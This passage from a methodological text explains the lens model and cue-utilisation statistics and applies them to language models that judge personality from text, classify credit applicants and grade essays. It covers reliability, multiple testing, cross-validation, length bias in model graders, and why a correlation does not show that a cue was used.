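Now suppose that *C* is .10. The second half of the equation becomes .10 × √(.87 × .60), or .07, and achievement rises to about .25. This weak correlation between the errors accounts for more than a quarter of the judge's accuracy because the two cues leave most of the variation in both the scores and the ratings unexplained.

A positive *C* may arise because the analyst has left out a cue. If extraverts write more about parties, and the judge gives higher ratings to people who do, then users who write about parties will tend to have both questionnaire scores and ratings above the predicted values. The judge may also use a measured cue in a nonlinear way that matches how the cue relates to the trait. For example, exclamation marks might indicate extraversion only in posts about other people, and the judge might take them into account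 only in such posts. A regression that adds up the two cues will miss this pattern in both the questionnaire scores and the ratings.

However, *C* can be zero even if the analyst has missed an important cue. If the judge gives higher ratings to users who write in capitals, and capitals are unrelated to the questionnaire's extraversion scores or to the other cues, omitting capitals from the analysis lowers *R*ₛ but leaves *C* at zero. So *C* can reveal a missing cue that makes the judge more accurate, but not one that is unrelated to extraversion. If the judge uses a missing valid cue in the wrong direction, *C* can be negative.

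An analyst could apply the equation separately to the men and the women whom Peters and Matz studied. A lower *R*ₑ for men would suggest that the measured cues in their updates reveal less about them, and a lower *G* would suggest that the model's weights fit women's updates better. But the overall correlations were similar for men and women, so any such differences would have to be small or offset each other. The equation also cannot explain errors in the average level of the ratings.

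### How well human judges do

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. Some papers studied several tasks or conditions, so the data covered 259 environments in all. On average, 19 people took part in each, and each person made 88 judgements. The mean values were

| Term | Mean |
|---|---|
| Achievement, *r*ₐ | .55 |
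| Matching, *G* | .81 |
| Consistency, *R*ₛ | .80 |
| Environmental predictability, *R*ₑ | .79 |
| Correlation between errors, *C* | .05 |

Karelaia and Hogarth's journal version, also called *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and likewise concludes that achievement is fairly high on average.

People's weights were usually in roughly the right proportions, but applying them inconsistently lost a good deal of accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated what would happen if each judge were replaced by a regression fitted to that judge's own judgements, which would apply the same weights every time. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. Its achievement is *G* × *R*ₑ, which averaged .64, compared with .55 for the judges. The regression leaves out anything the judge knew that the cues did not capture, but this reduced accuracy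 less than the judge's inconsistency did. These estimates come from the data used to fit the regressions, and a proper test would use new cases.

The average of .55 probably overstates achievement in everyday judgement. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues, and 186 of the 259 environments allowed people to learn over repeated blocks of trials. Achievement averaged .60 in these learning environments and .44 in the others. The learning tasks were also more predictable, but learning still made a difference after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for this. Average matching was .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more than three.

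Experts' achievement was no higher than novices'. Their matching was lower on average, at .68 compared with .83, but they faced less predictable tasks. After adjusting for this and for *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices, but their matching and achievement were no better.

The average for *C*, .05, is harder to interpret because it rests partly on an assumption. Many experimental papers did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases, which they consider reasonable because of how the experimenters generated the data. In environments with expert judges, *C* averaged .17.

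Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann criticised earlier meta-analyses for not correcting for measurement error. If a questionnaire measures extraversion imprecisely, even a perfect judge's ratings will correlate with its scores at less than 1. They analysed 31 studies, leaving out any in which judges received feedback, because people such as physicians and managers often learn little about whether their judgements were right. Their corrections raised the estimates of the lens model's components and of the advantage of bootstrapping.

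### A language model as the judge

The judge in the equation need not be human. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used policy capturing to compare language models with a bank. They asked five models to classify each of 1,000 people from a German credit dataset as a good or bad risk, based on 20 cues such as loan duration, credit history and employment. They then used a form of regression for binary outcomes to estimate the weights behind the bank's classifications and each model's.

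For the main comparison, Weller and Barkett took 600 applicants, half of whom the bank had rated good. The cues predicted the models' decisions very well. Given one applicant whom a model rated good and another whom it rated bad, the regression ranked the two correctly 91 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For the bank's own decisions, the figure was 78 per cent. Yet the models agreed with the bank on only 44 to 54 per cent of applicants, about as often as a coin toss would.

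Weller and Barkett measured how similar two sets of weights were by their cosine, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If the cues are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations, the cosine is the same as *G* in an ordinary regression, so in the Facebook example it would also be .79. The cosines between the models' weights and the bank's ranged from −.25 to .06. GPT-5.4-nano was the most predictable of the five models but the least accurate, because its policy had little to do with the bank's.

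This does not show that the models judged credit risk badly, because the criterion was the bank's past classification. The bank's policy gave noticeable weight to sex and marital status and to being a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett point out that a model that matched these weights might reproduce discrimination.

The models also differed greatly in leniency. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 per cent of the applicants good and GPT-5.4-mini 68 per cent, though each agreed with the bank about half the time. Comparing cue weights alone would not show this difference in leniency.

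A language model is in some respects a much more convenient judge than a person, because a researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times. This helps to separate two things that *R*ₛ combines. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann describe consistency both as the correlation between the judgements and the cues and as the extent to which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information. But a judge who counts exclamation marks only in posts about other people may give the same answer every time and still have an *R*ₛ below 1, because a regression that adds up the cues cannot represent that rule.

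It is hard to tell such a rule from carelessness in a human judge, who may remember her first answer when she sees a case again. With a language model, the researcher can repeat the question in a new conversation. If two runs over the same texts correlate at .73, random variation alone limits *R*ₛ for a single run to about .85, the square root of .73. Averaging ten runs raises this limit to about .98. If *R*ₛ is still only .60, random variation is not the main reason, and the researcher should look for a missing cue or a nonlinear rule.

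The uncertainty in a correlation depends on the number of different cases, so repeating a question does not replace judging more texts. When the correlation is small, its standard error is roughly 1/√*n*. With 88 cases, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the standard error is about .11, so a true correlation of zero could easily appear as .15. With 10,000 cases, it is .01. Few people would judge 10,000 Facebook users, but a model can if the researcher has the texts.

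Human judges change during a study as they learn or get tired. In the learning studies with results from both the beginning and the end, Karelaia and Hogarth found that achievement rose by an average of .18. A single set of cue weights for the whole study would average over such changes. If a model's parameters stay fixed and the researcher starts each case in a new conversation, earlier cases cannot influence its later judgements. This advantage disappears if the researcher puts several cases into one prompt or the company replaces the model halfway through.

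Clearing the memory does not make the policy linear, however. Brunswik emphasised that people can substitute one cue for another, as when the tourist cannot see all the floors of a building and relies on the neighbouring buildings instead. Scholten and colleagues argue that the lens model equation does not explain this substitution, because it gives each judge one fixed set of weights. Even without memory of other cases, a language model can also give a word more importance in one text than in another, so the regression weights are still averages across texts.

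The prompt can also change the policy. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned best from information about the task, such as how the cues relate to the criterion. Weller and Barkett similarly told models which cues an institution had treated as strong or weak indicators. In a second study, of 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, this raised the cosine between GPT-5.4-nano's weights and the court's from −.21 to about .70. In the credit study, the same kind of instruction left every model at .21 or below. The estimated weights therefore describe a model's policy under a particular prompt, and another prompt may produce a different policy.

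Weller and Barkett also knew exactly what information the models had, because their credit cues were entries in a form. A collection of Facebook updates has no such list, so the analyst must decide what to measure. Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar difference among human judges. *C* averaged .03 when experimenters supplied the cue values and .13 when judges had to work them out. They take this as a sign that the judges relied on information that the regressions left out. A language model that reads free text can do the same, and it has far more to choose from than the few cues in most of these experiments.

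## Correlating a model's judgements with language features: the procedure and its findings

When a model judges free text, such as a LinkedIn profile or an essay, an analyst can find only the cues she has measured. The statistics are simple, but if the analyst skips a step, they can produce impressive results from random numbers.

### Texts and repeated judgements

The texts need to resemble the ones the analyst wants to draw conclusions about, because a cue that matters in job applications may not matter in chat messages. They also need to be long enough. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested language models on three collections that personality researchers often use. The median length was 726 words for stream-of-consciousness essays and about 318 for Facebook updates merged by author, but only 25 for Reddit posts. In a 25-word post, a single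 angry word makes up 4 per cent of the text, and its presence or absence is a poor guide to how often the author writes angrily.

The model then judges every text more than once, each time in a new conversation. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Marengo and colleagues set it to 0.5, while Di Cursi and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. At 0, repeated answers agree almost perfectly, but this can be misleading. A model that gives "3" a probability of .51 and "4" a probability of .49 will answer 3 every time, although a slightly different prompt might well change the answer to 4.

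The correlation between two rounds of ratings is their retest reliability. Random variation between rounds limits *R*ₛ to the square root of this reliability, and it weakens the correlation with each single cue by the same factor:

observed correlation = correlation with the stable part × √reliability

The stable part is the average rating that the model would give a text over endless repetitions. Härtel had Microsoft's Copilot rate LinkedIn profiles twice and found reliabilities from .31 to .81, depending on the trait. The table shows how these reliabilities affect the observed correlation for a cue that correlates at .50 with the stable part.

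| Ratings | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with any cue | The .50 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, most reliable trait | .81 | .90 | .45 |
| One run, least reliable trait | .31 | .56 | .28 |
| Average of two runs, least reliable trait | .47 | .69 | .34 |
| Average of ten runs, least reliable trait | .82 | .90 | .45 |

The last two rows use the standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* runs, *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one run. With single runs, the cue would look much more important for one trait than for the other, even though it matters equally for both. Averaging ten runs removes this difference. Errors in measuring the cue also shrink correlations. If a cue's reliability is .70, its correlations are multiplied by a further √.70, or .84.

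### Dictionaries, coders and other models

The most common way to measure cues in text is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that contains word lists for categories such as anger, family and first-person pronouns. It calculates the percentage of words in a text that belong to each category. *From direct scoring to cue integration* (Yang and Li, 2026) used the program's 2015 dictionary, which has 93 standard categories.

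LIWC gives the same text the same scores every time, and anyone can check how it produced them. But it counts "angry" as an anger word even in "I was not angry", and its results depend on its word lists. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, a meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, combined studies that relate LIWC categories to the Big Five. Words about the home correlated with openness at −.16 in studies that used the 2001 dictionary, −.07 with the 2007 version and −.03 with the 2015 version. The studies also differed in other ways, so the dictionary may not explain all of the difference.

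For essays, researchers measure other features. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) uses 32 linguistic features covering vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion and errors, plus the word count. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) extracts 108 features from Estonian essays, about half of them grammatical. The share of different words in a text falls as the text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so a simple measure of vocabulary richness tends to give shorter texts higher scores. The study of undergraduate assignments therefore includes variants that correct for length.

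A dictionary cannot measure some cues, such as whether a profile photo looks professional. People can code these by hand, ideally with two coders working separately so that the analyst can check their agreement.

A language model can also rate the cues. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* found that across four datasets, such models classified psychological constructs in text as well as or better than dictionaries and purpose-built programs. However, Low (2026) points out that researchers generally don't check these measures for reliability and validity as they would check a questionnaire. In cue utilisation analysis, there is a further problem if the model that judges extraversion also rates how sociable each post sounds. Both ratings may come from the same overall impression, which would make the cue seem to explain the judgement very well. Using a different model to rate the cues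 reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it, since GPT-4o and Gemini agreed strongly in the study by Marengo and colleagues.

### Chance findings among dozens of cues

Correlating each cue with the averaged ratings gives a column of utilisation values. Suppose that the analyst tests 90 LIWC categories and that none of them has anything to do with the ratings. At the usual threshold of *p* < .05, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so she should expect

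90 × .05 = 4.5

significant cues. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − .95⁹⁰, or 99 per cent. Across five traits, she would run 450 tests and expect 22 or 23 false positives.

LIWC categories overlap, which makes false positives harder to notice. The overlap doesn't change their expected number, but they tend to occur in related groups. If anger words correlate with the ratings by chance, swear words and negative emotion words probably will too, and three related cues look like a coherent finding.

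The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here .05/90 = .00056. With 406 texts, a correlation then has to reach about .17 instead of .10 to be significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The analyst ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than .05 × rank/90, and accepts that cue and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted cues should be false positives.

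Language models can judge so many texts that even very weak correlations are often statistically significant. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of .02 reaches the usual threshold for significance, although it accounts for 0.04 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The size of a correlation then matters much more than its significance. *The Kernel of Truth* applies both criteria, and its list of shared cues includes only those with statistically significant correlations of at least .05.

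### Regression and unseen texts

The next step is to regress the ratings on all the cues together, as in policy capturing. This works poorly when cues overlap. In *The Kernel of Truth*, emotion words in general correlated at .87 with positive emotion words, and the regression failed until the researchers dropped one of the two categories. Even if only two cues overlap this much, the uncertainty of each cue's weight roughly doubles, and changing a few texts can shift the apparent importance from one cue to the other.

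When cues overlap, an analyst can drop one of them, merge related cues into a few components, or use ridge regression, which keeps weights close to zero unless the data strongly support larger ones. The study of undergraduate assignments merged its linguistic features into six components, while Yang and Li used ridge regression. Whole types of cue can also overlap. *Towards a better understanding of social judgments using machine learning* found that what people said and how they said it both predicted human judges' ratings of their performance. Combining the two improved the predictions only a little, because they contained similar information.

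A regression with many cues fits some of the noise in its data. If the cues are all irrelevant, the share of the variation that it appears to explain, *R*², still averages

number of cues / (number of texts − 1)

A regression with LIWC's 93 categories and the 374 people in Yang and Li's study would appear to explain 25 per cent of the variance by chance alone. With 32 cues and 406 profiles, the figure would be 8 per cent.

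For this reason, the analyst has to test the regression on texts she did not use to fit it. In fivefold cross-validation, she splits the texts into five groups, fits the regression to four of them, predicts the ratings in the fifth, and repeats this until every text has a prediction. On unseen texts, *R*² can be negative, which means that predicting the average rating for every text would have produced smaller squared errors. Texts by the same person belong in the same group. Otherwise the regression can predict well by relying on that person's writing habits, and will do worse with new authors.

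### Comparing the model with the criterion and with people

If a criterion is available, the analyst correlates the same cues with it to get a column of validity values. If people have judged the same texts, their ratings provide a third column. Petrasch's conference talk *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments* proposes an extended lens model for this purpose and warns that merely correlating an AI's judgements with a human criterion can lead to wrong conclusions. Human ratings are often averaged over several judges, which removes much of each judge's inconsistency, so a fair comparison uses averaged ratings from the model too.

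Validity values can go out of date. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found several expected links between people's personalities and their own writing, such as more agreeable people using fewer swear words. These cues might no longer be reliable when a language model helps with the writing. Validity values computed from 2010 Facebook updates may therefore be a poor guide to profiles that people write with a language model today.

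Finally, the analyst regresses the model's errors on the cues. If the ratings and the criterion use the same scale, the error is simply the rating minus the criterion, and for an ordinary regression on the same cues and texts

*b*(error) = *b*(judge) − *b*(environment)

In the earlier example of a judge who rates extraversion, the weights for the error are −.10 for mentions of other people (.20 − .30) and +.40 for exclamation marks (.60 − .20). The judge overrates people who use many exclamation marks and slightly underrates those who mention others.

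The subtraction gives the same weights as the regression, but the regression also shows how uncertain each difference is. The analyst can add the writer's sex to the regression and let the cues have different weights for men and women, to investigate directly the larger errors for men that Peters and Matz found. To find out whether the model rates everyone too high, she should use the original scales, because standardising both sets of scores hides this.

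Relating the errors to the criterion itself is riskier. Even without a bias towards the middle, any judge with limited accuracy will tend to overrate people who score very low and underrate those who score very high, because the judge can't identify them.

### Which words human judges respond to

*The Kernel of Truth* provides a human benchmark. It combines 25 sets of results on validity, covering about 84,000 people who had described their own personalities, but only five on utilisation, covering 1,637 people whose personalities observers had rated. The table gives some of the correlations, which the researchers adjusted for the imprecision of the personality scores. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism.

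| Trait | Cue | Validity | Observers' utilisation | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | swear words | −.10 | −.39 | −.39 |
| Agreeableness | family words | .07 | −.05 | .27 |
| Emotional stability | "I", "me" and "my" | −.10 | −.29 | −.51 |
| Extraversion | number of words | .03 | .31 | .16 |
| Extraversion | anger words | −.02 | .17 | −.11 |
| Openness | words over six letters | .11 | .09 | .42 |
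| Openness | swear words | .02 | −.16 | .08 |

The gap between validity and utilisation in the first two columns of numbers does not mean that observers give swearing far too much weight when they judge agreeableness. A judge who used only the LIWC categories, and combined them in the best proportions, would also show utilisation well above validity, because nothing else would affect her ratings, whereas many things besides word use are associated with agreeableness. Her utilisation of a cue would equal its validity divided by *R*ₑ, the environmental predictability. The last column gives this figure, calculated using the meta-analysis's estimates of how much of each trait the categories explain. The results are approximate because the validities are rounded.

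So the observers' use of swear words to judge agreeableness was about right, but they appear to have made mistakes elsewhere. They took angry words as a sign of extraversion and swearing as a sign of low openness, neither of which the self-reports support. They also made little use of long words as a sign of openness and no use of family words as a sign of agreeableness, although both were valid cues.

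Some of the mistakes may not be real. Word count has a validity of only .03 for extraversion in writing, but .23 in speech. Some of the observer ratings come from studies of speech, where relying on talkativeness would be sensible. The estimates are also very uncertain, with only five sets of results. For example, the 95 per cent interval for swearing and agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07.

Of the 260 pairings of 52 categories with five traits, 20 passed the test of size and significance for both validity and utilisation. In all 20, the observers used the cue in the right direction. Chance would very rarely produce such a list, since the same cue would have to give a false positive on both measures.

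Before adjustment for imprecise personality scores, all the categories together explained about 4 per cent of the variation in self-reports and 31 per cent of the variation in observers' ratings. The second figure is probably too high, because the regression used 51 categories and correlations from very few studies. Taking square roots gives an *R*ₑ of about .20 and an *R*ₛ of about .55. A judge whose accuracy came entirely from adding up LIWC categories could therefore not exceed .20, but Peters and Matz's ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with self-reports at .29. Unless word counts are unusually informative in Facebook updates, those models must have responded to something valid that LIWC does not measure, or combined its categories in some way other than adding them up.

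### Copilot's ratings of LinkedIn profiles

Härtel's study comes closest so far to the analysis that Peters and Matz proposed. It used 406 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had taken personality and intelligence tests. Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, rated each profile twice on the Big Five, narcissism and intelligence. The researchers also coded 32 cues in the profiles.

Copilot's ratings correlated with the test scores at .24 for intelligence and .20 for both openness and extraversion, but showed no convincing relation for the less visible traits. Unreliable ratings can explain only a little of the weakness of these correlations. If a trait has a reliability of .81 and a validity of .20, perfectly stable ratings would raise its validity only to .22. At a reliability of .31, the same validity would rise to .36, a substantial gain but still a modest correlation.

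For a rough comparison with human readers, an earlier study, *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles*, reports that someone who uses a profile to judge which of two people is more extraverted is 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong, or right 60 per cent of the time. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, this corresponds to a correlation of about .31, and Copilot's correlation of .20 corresponds to being right about 56 per cent of the time. The profiles and the people differed between the studies, so this doesn't prove that human readers are better.

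Härtel concludes from the 32 cues that Copilot was accurate because it used information in the profiles with some consistency and some sensitivity to valid signals, which fits a lens model account. In *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen*, Härtel, Schuler and Back had already used machine learning to predict narcissism and intelligence from valid LinkedIn cues.

Copilot also overgeneralised cues, treating a feature that might indicate one trait as evidence about others. An analyst can detect this by comparing the utilisation columns for different traits. Human observers do something similar with swearing. In *The Kernel of Truth*, swearing correlates with their ratings of openness (−.16), conscientiousness (−.35), extraversion (.19) and agreeableness (−.39), but its validity is close to zero for openness and extraversion. On LinkedIn, a long list of achievements might raise the ratings of several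 traits, which would help explain why, as Härtel also found, Copilot's ratings did not separate the traits well.

The ratings were also too favourable and covered too narrow a range. A uniform shift upwards leaves correlations unchanged, but a narrow range can reduce them because profiles that differ slightly receive the same rating. An employer who looked only at one applicant's scores would not see either problem.

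OwnYourAI's *In the Blink of an AI*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that the traits Copilot rated least reliably also had the lowest average cue utilisation, and concludes that Copilot applied less consistent rules to them. But random variation in the ratings would produce the same pattern by itself. Even if each cue's correlation with the stable part of the ratings stayed the same, a drop in reliability from .81 to .31 would reduce every observed correlation by 38 per cent. The analyst therefore has to correct for reliability before comparing traits.

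According to the same summary, Copilot rated women higher on openness although their test scores were no higher, and it rated older people as more conscientious, extraverted and narcissistic than their test scores justified. Regressing these errors on the 32 cues could help show where the differences come from. For example, older people have longer work histories. If the overestimates for older people disappeared once the regression included work history length, that cue would be a plausible cause.

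With 32 cues and seven traits, an analyst makes 224 tests and should expect about 11 false positives if none of the cues is related to the model's judgements. Overall patterns, such as the average utilisation for a trait, are therefore safer to interpret than any single cue.

Härtel argues that it is potentially harmful to claim that language models can validly infer personality from LinkedIn, because such claims encourage employers to adopt practices that lead to invalid and unfair decisions. The evidence supports this argument for Copilot as tested. The support is weaker for current models, but even a model with better language skills cannot infer a person's neuroticism from a profile that contains no information about it.

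### Spoken answers about a picture

Yang and Li used newer models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2, and a task that draws out more personal material. They recruited 374 people at workplace training sessions. Participants completed a Big Five questionnaire and, about a day later, looked at a picture of numbered characters. They then said aloud which character most resembled them at work, with family and with friends, and which characters they liked most and least. Software transcribed the answers.

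The researchers compared several ways of predicting the questionnaire scores from the transcripts. They trained a ridge regression on LIWC categories, and they asked GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 for direct ratings. They also had each model extract specific evidence from the answers, then trained another program to convert this evidence into scores. The table shows how three of these approaches correlated with the questionnaire scores.

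| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC regression | .09 | −.06 | .11 | .06 | −.08 |
| GPT-5.4, direct rating | .46 | .18 | .09 | .13 | .14 |
| DeepSeek's evidence plus training | .44 | .24 | .29 | .20 | .15 |

Yang and Li report an average of .079 for LIWC, but they calculated it without the minus signs. The regression's predictions go in the wrong direction for two traits, so it failed on those traits. The average is .02 when the signs are kept.

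For extraversion, GPT-5.4 reached .46 and LIWC only .09 on the same transcripts. In a lens model equation with LIWC categories as the cues, nearly all of GPT-5.4's accuracy would therefore fall into *C*, the term for what the regressions miss. LIWC would probably have done better with a larger sample, since 374 people are few for 93 categories. Still, a cue utilisation analysis that correlated GPT-5.4's ratings with LIWC categories alone would probably explain little about why the ratings were accurate.

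The evidence the models extracted comes closer to what they respond to. GPT-5.4's evidence scores correlated with its own direct ratings at .80 for extraversion, .53 for agreeableness and neuroticism, .47 for conscientiousness and .33 for openness. They correlated with the questionnaire at .45 for extraversion but only .07 to .19 for the other traits. In lens model terms, these cues had high utilisation and mostly low validity. But GPT-5.4 produced both the cues and the ratings, so some of the utilisation may come from one impression that shaped both. A model's cues and ratings don't always agree, though, as DeepSeek's evidence about neuroticism correlated with its direct ratings at only .08.

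Yang and Li also list individual cues that correlate with questionnaire scores in the direction theory predicts. For example, people whose answers showed consideration for others' boundaries scored higher on agreeableness, with a correlation of .20 (interval .04 to .34). The sample was only 149 people, and the researchers selected the listed cues because they fitted theory, so this result is better evidence that the extraction can work than that this cue matters.

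Combining the extracted evidence with training on questionnaire scores gave the best results on average, but Yang and Li do not credit the evidence alone, because the direct ratings received no such training. The extracted evidence may be best used to track where each cue comes from. When people explained which character was most like them, 82 to 91 per cent of the answers were directly about themselves, compared with almost none when they explained which character they disliked. A program that only counts words could treat a complaint about a lazy character as evidence that the speaker is lazy, although it shows what the speaker condemns.

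Yang and Li found that both models overrated people who scored low on agreeableness or conscientiousness and underrated those who scored high on neuroticism or openness. They interpret these errors as a pull towards an "acceptable center". The table compares the errors, on a nine-point scale, with those of a judge who gives everyone the sample average.

| People | GPT-5.4's error | DeepSeek's error | Error of the constant judge |
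|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | +4.43 | +4.27 | +3.74 |
| Low conscientiousness | +4.25 | +3.89 | +3.84 |
| High neuroticism | −2.34 | −3.52 | −3.95 |
| High openness | −1.87 | −2.14 | −1.85 |

The constant judge's ratings don't depend on what is acceptable, yet its errors are nearly as large as the models', or larger. Most of the pattern therefore follows from the models' inability to identify these people. Agreeableness may be an exception, because both models rated the least agreeable people above the average questionnaire score for the whole sample, which suggests general leniency. Di Cursi and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which GPT models also gave too many favourable ratings.

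For four of the five traits, *R*² was negative for both models' direct ratings, falling to −.69 for GPT-5.4 on neuroticism. To produce such a value, ratings must be at the wrong level overall or vary much more than their accuracy justifies. Ratings squeezed towards the true average could not produce it. One could look for the source by regressing the errors on the extracted evidence, for instance to test whether dutiful talk about an ideal job raises conscientiousness ratings more than it should.

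### Embeddings are not verdicts

Some studies relate LIWC categories to embeddings instead of ratings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Maharjan (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, computed embeddings for about 935,000 Reddit posts by 1,568 people who had reported their Big Five scores. A separate network learned to predict the scores from the embeddings, and its predictions were on average 45 per cent better than GPT-4o's direct ratings.

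Maharjan also found correlations between the embeddings and familiar features of the text. The strongest correlations were with social words for openness (.53), pronouns for agreeableness (.40) and political content for neuroticism (.63). Adding LIWC features did not improve the prediction, which suggests that the embeddings already contained that information.

These results do not show cue utilisation, because an embedding does not make judgements. It may contain the number of pronouns in a post even if a model that rates the post does not use that information. The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the study treated each post as an independent case, although there were about 600 posts per person. If one person's posts were in both the training and the test data, the network could have gained accuracy by recognising authors.

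### Length and style when models grade

Outside personality research, length has received more attention than any other cue. Teachers and companies use language models to mark essays and compare other models' answers, and a grader that rewards length would be easy to exploit.

Length is often a valid cue in essays. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) uses simple measures such as essay length and the number of unique words, which earlier work had found to correlate with essay scores at .6 or more. A model whose marks correlate with length at .6 may therefore be doing what human markers do. This utilisation value looks suspicious only if the validity of length is lower. The model may also be responding to something that correlates with length, such as the quality of the argument, since better students may both write more and argue better.

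*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) directly compares scoring models with human raters on French essays. It calculates how strongly linguistic features correlate with the final proficiency levels, and how much these correlations change when the levels come from a single human rater or a single scoring model. The average change was only about .01 for either, and the models' levels correlated slightly more strongly with the features than the human raters' did. The models were trained for the task, so it isn't surprising that they reproduced the pattern in human scores. That explanation doesn't apply to a general assistant that has only been told to mark an essay.

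The study of undergraduate assignments handles this kind of untrained variation by fitting a separate regression to each model's marks. It concludes that agreement between machine and human marks is specific to the model, prompt and institution. A table of cue weights for one model at one university could therefore mislead another university that uses a different prompt.

Researchers can hold quality roughly constant by having models compare answers that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with models that listen to spoken answers, using pairs whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. A model with no preference for length should favour the longer answer about half the time. Every model favoured it more often than chance could explain. This preference had little effect on the overall ranking of the systems that produced the answers. Only about a fifth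 of all pairs had been rated equally good, and the longer answers did not come mainly from any one system.

Human raters may score two answers as equal in quality but overlook something useful in the longer one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by padding answers with filler. Three of its five judges preferred the padded version, with scores of .24 to .44 on an index where zero means no preference, while a Claude model slightly preferred the original (−.12). All five judges could usually recognise a complete answer when it was paired with a truncated one, so even those that preferred padding were not responding to length alone.

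Other work finds that answer length has hardly any effect. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) checked whether its model judge rewarded longer answers to questions about polymers. The correlations between length and score were no higher than .15, so length accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but did not score higher for it.

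An overall correlation near zero can hide two patterns, and this study checked for both. First, the relation between length and score could be positive in some tasks and negative in others, so that pooling the tasks cancels the effects. The direction did differ between tasks, but it also differed between models' answers within the same type of task, which does not look like a stable preference for length. Second, the relation could be curved, which a single correlation cannot represent. Answers with the top score of 7 were shorter than those with a score of 6.

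The weak correlations for polymers are consistent with the clear preference for longer answers in *AudioJudge*. Polymer answers presumably differ a good deal in correctness, so length would have little effect on their scores, whereas the spoken answers were equally good by design. *AudioJudge* notes that the preference mainly affects pairs that are close in quality. A grader can therefore show almost no correlation between length and score across answers of mixed quality and still choose the longer of two good ones.

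## Why a correlation does not show that a cue was used

Once an analyst has found a cue that predicts a model's judgements, it is tempting to argue like this:

1. Exclamation marks predict the model's extraversion ratings.
2. The prediction holds on new texts.
3. Therefore the model used the exclamation marks.

Researchers can easily infer from a correlation that a cue was used without noticing that they have done so. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, write that statistical models of doctors' judgements reveal the "importance attached" to pieces of information that are "determinants" of their decisions. Peters and Matz similarly treated agreement between ChatGPT and users' friends as a sign that both used similar cues.

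The conclusion is about cue influence, which is how much the rating would change if only the exclamation marks changed, but the premises are only about cue utilisation, which is an association between the exclamation marks and the ratings. Testing the prediction on held-out texts makes chance an unlikely explanation for that association. However, exclamation marks may accompany something else that the model responds to, and if they do so throughout the collection of texts, they will also predict the ratings of the held-out texts.

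The analyst can rule out more explanations than researchers who study diet and disease can. The users wrote their updates before the model rated them, so the ratings cannot have affected the exclamation marks. If the prompt is the same for everyone, only the text and random variation can make the ratings differ between users. Any rival explanation must therefore be another feature of the text, but a text has countless features.

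### A proxy cue

Suppose that a model rates extraversion from Facebook updates and responds to only one cue, A, which is how much the user writes about socialising. With everything measured in standard deviations, the weight of A is .60. Cue B, the number of exclamation marks, correlates at .70 with A, and the model ignores it. A user who is one standard deviation above average on exclamation marks will be, on average, .70 standard deviations above average on socialising. The correlation between exclamation marks and ratings is therefore

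.70 × .60 = .42

Exclamation marks are a proxy cue here, so deleting all of them would not change any rating. Yet their correlation of .42 with the ratings would easily pass a strict correction for multiple tests and would reappear in a new sample from the same source. They would also predict about 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings of new users.

This mistake is easy to make with real data. In the study by Peters and Matz, both GPT models rated older users as more conscientious than younger ones, and older users also scored higher on the questionnaires they completed themselves. Anything that older people write about more often, such as children or mortgages, will therefore tend to correlate with the models' conscientiousness ratings, whether or not it affects those ratings.

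If the analyst has measured both cues, a regression can separate them. The weight for exclamation marks is

*b*(B) = (.42 − .60 × .70) / (1 − .70²) = 0

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) illustrates the same problem with the example of a judge who estimates people's intelligence from their school record and their father's IQ. If these two cues are highly correlated, the father's IQ might appear important even though the judge ignored it. Hoffman's solution was the relative weight, which is a cue's regression weight multiplied by its correlation with the judgements and divided by *R*². The relative weights add up to 1. If the judge ignored the father's IQ, its regression weight is zero, so its relative weight is zero too.

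This works under Hoffman's conditions, where the judges received a fixed list of scores for each person and the analyst put exactly those scores into the regression. The analyst therefore knew everything the judges had to go on and had measured it without error, but neither condition holds when a language model reads free text.

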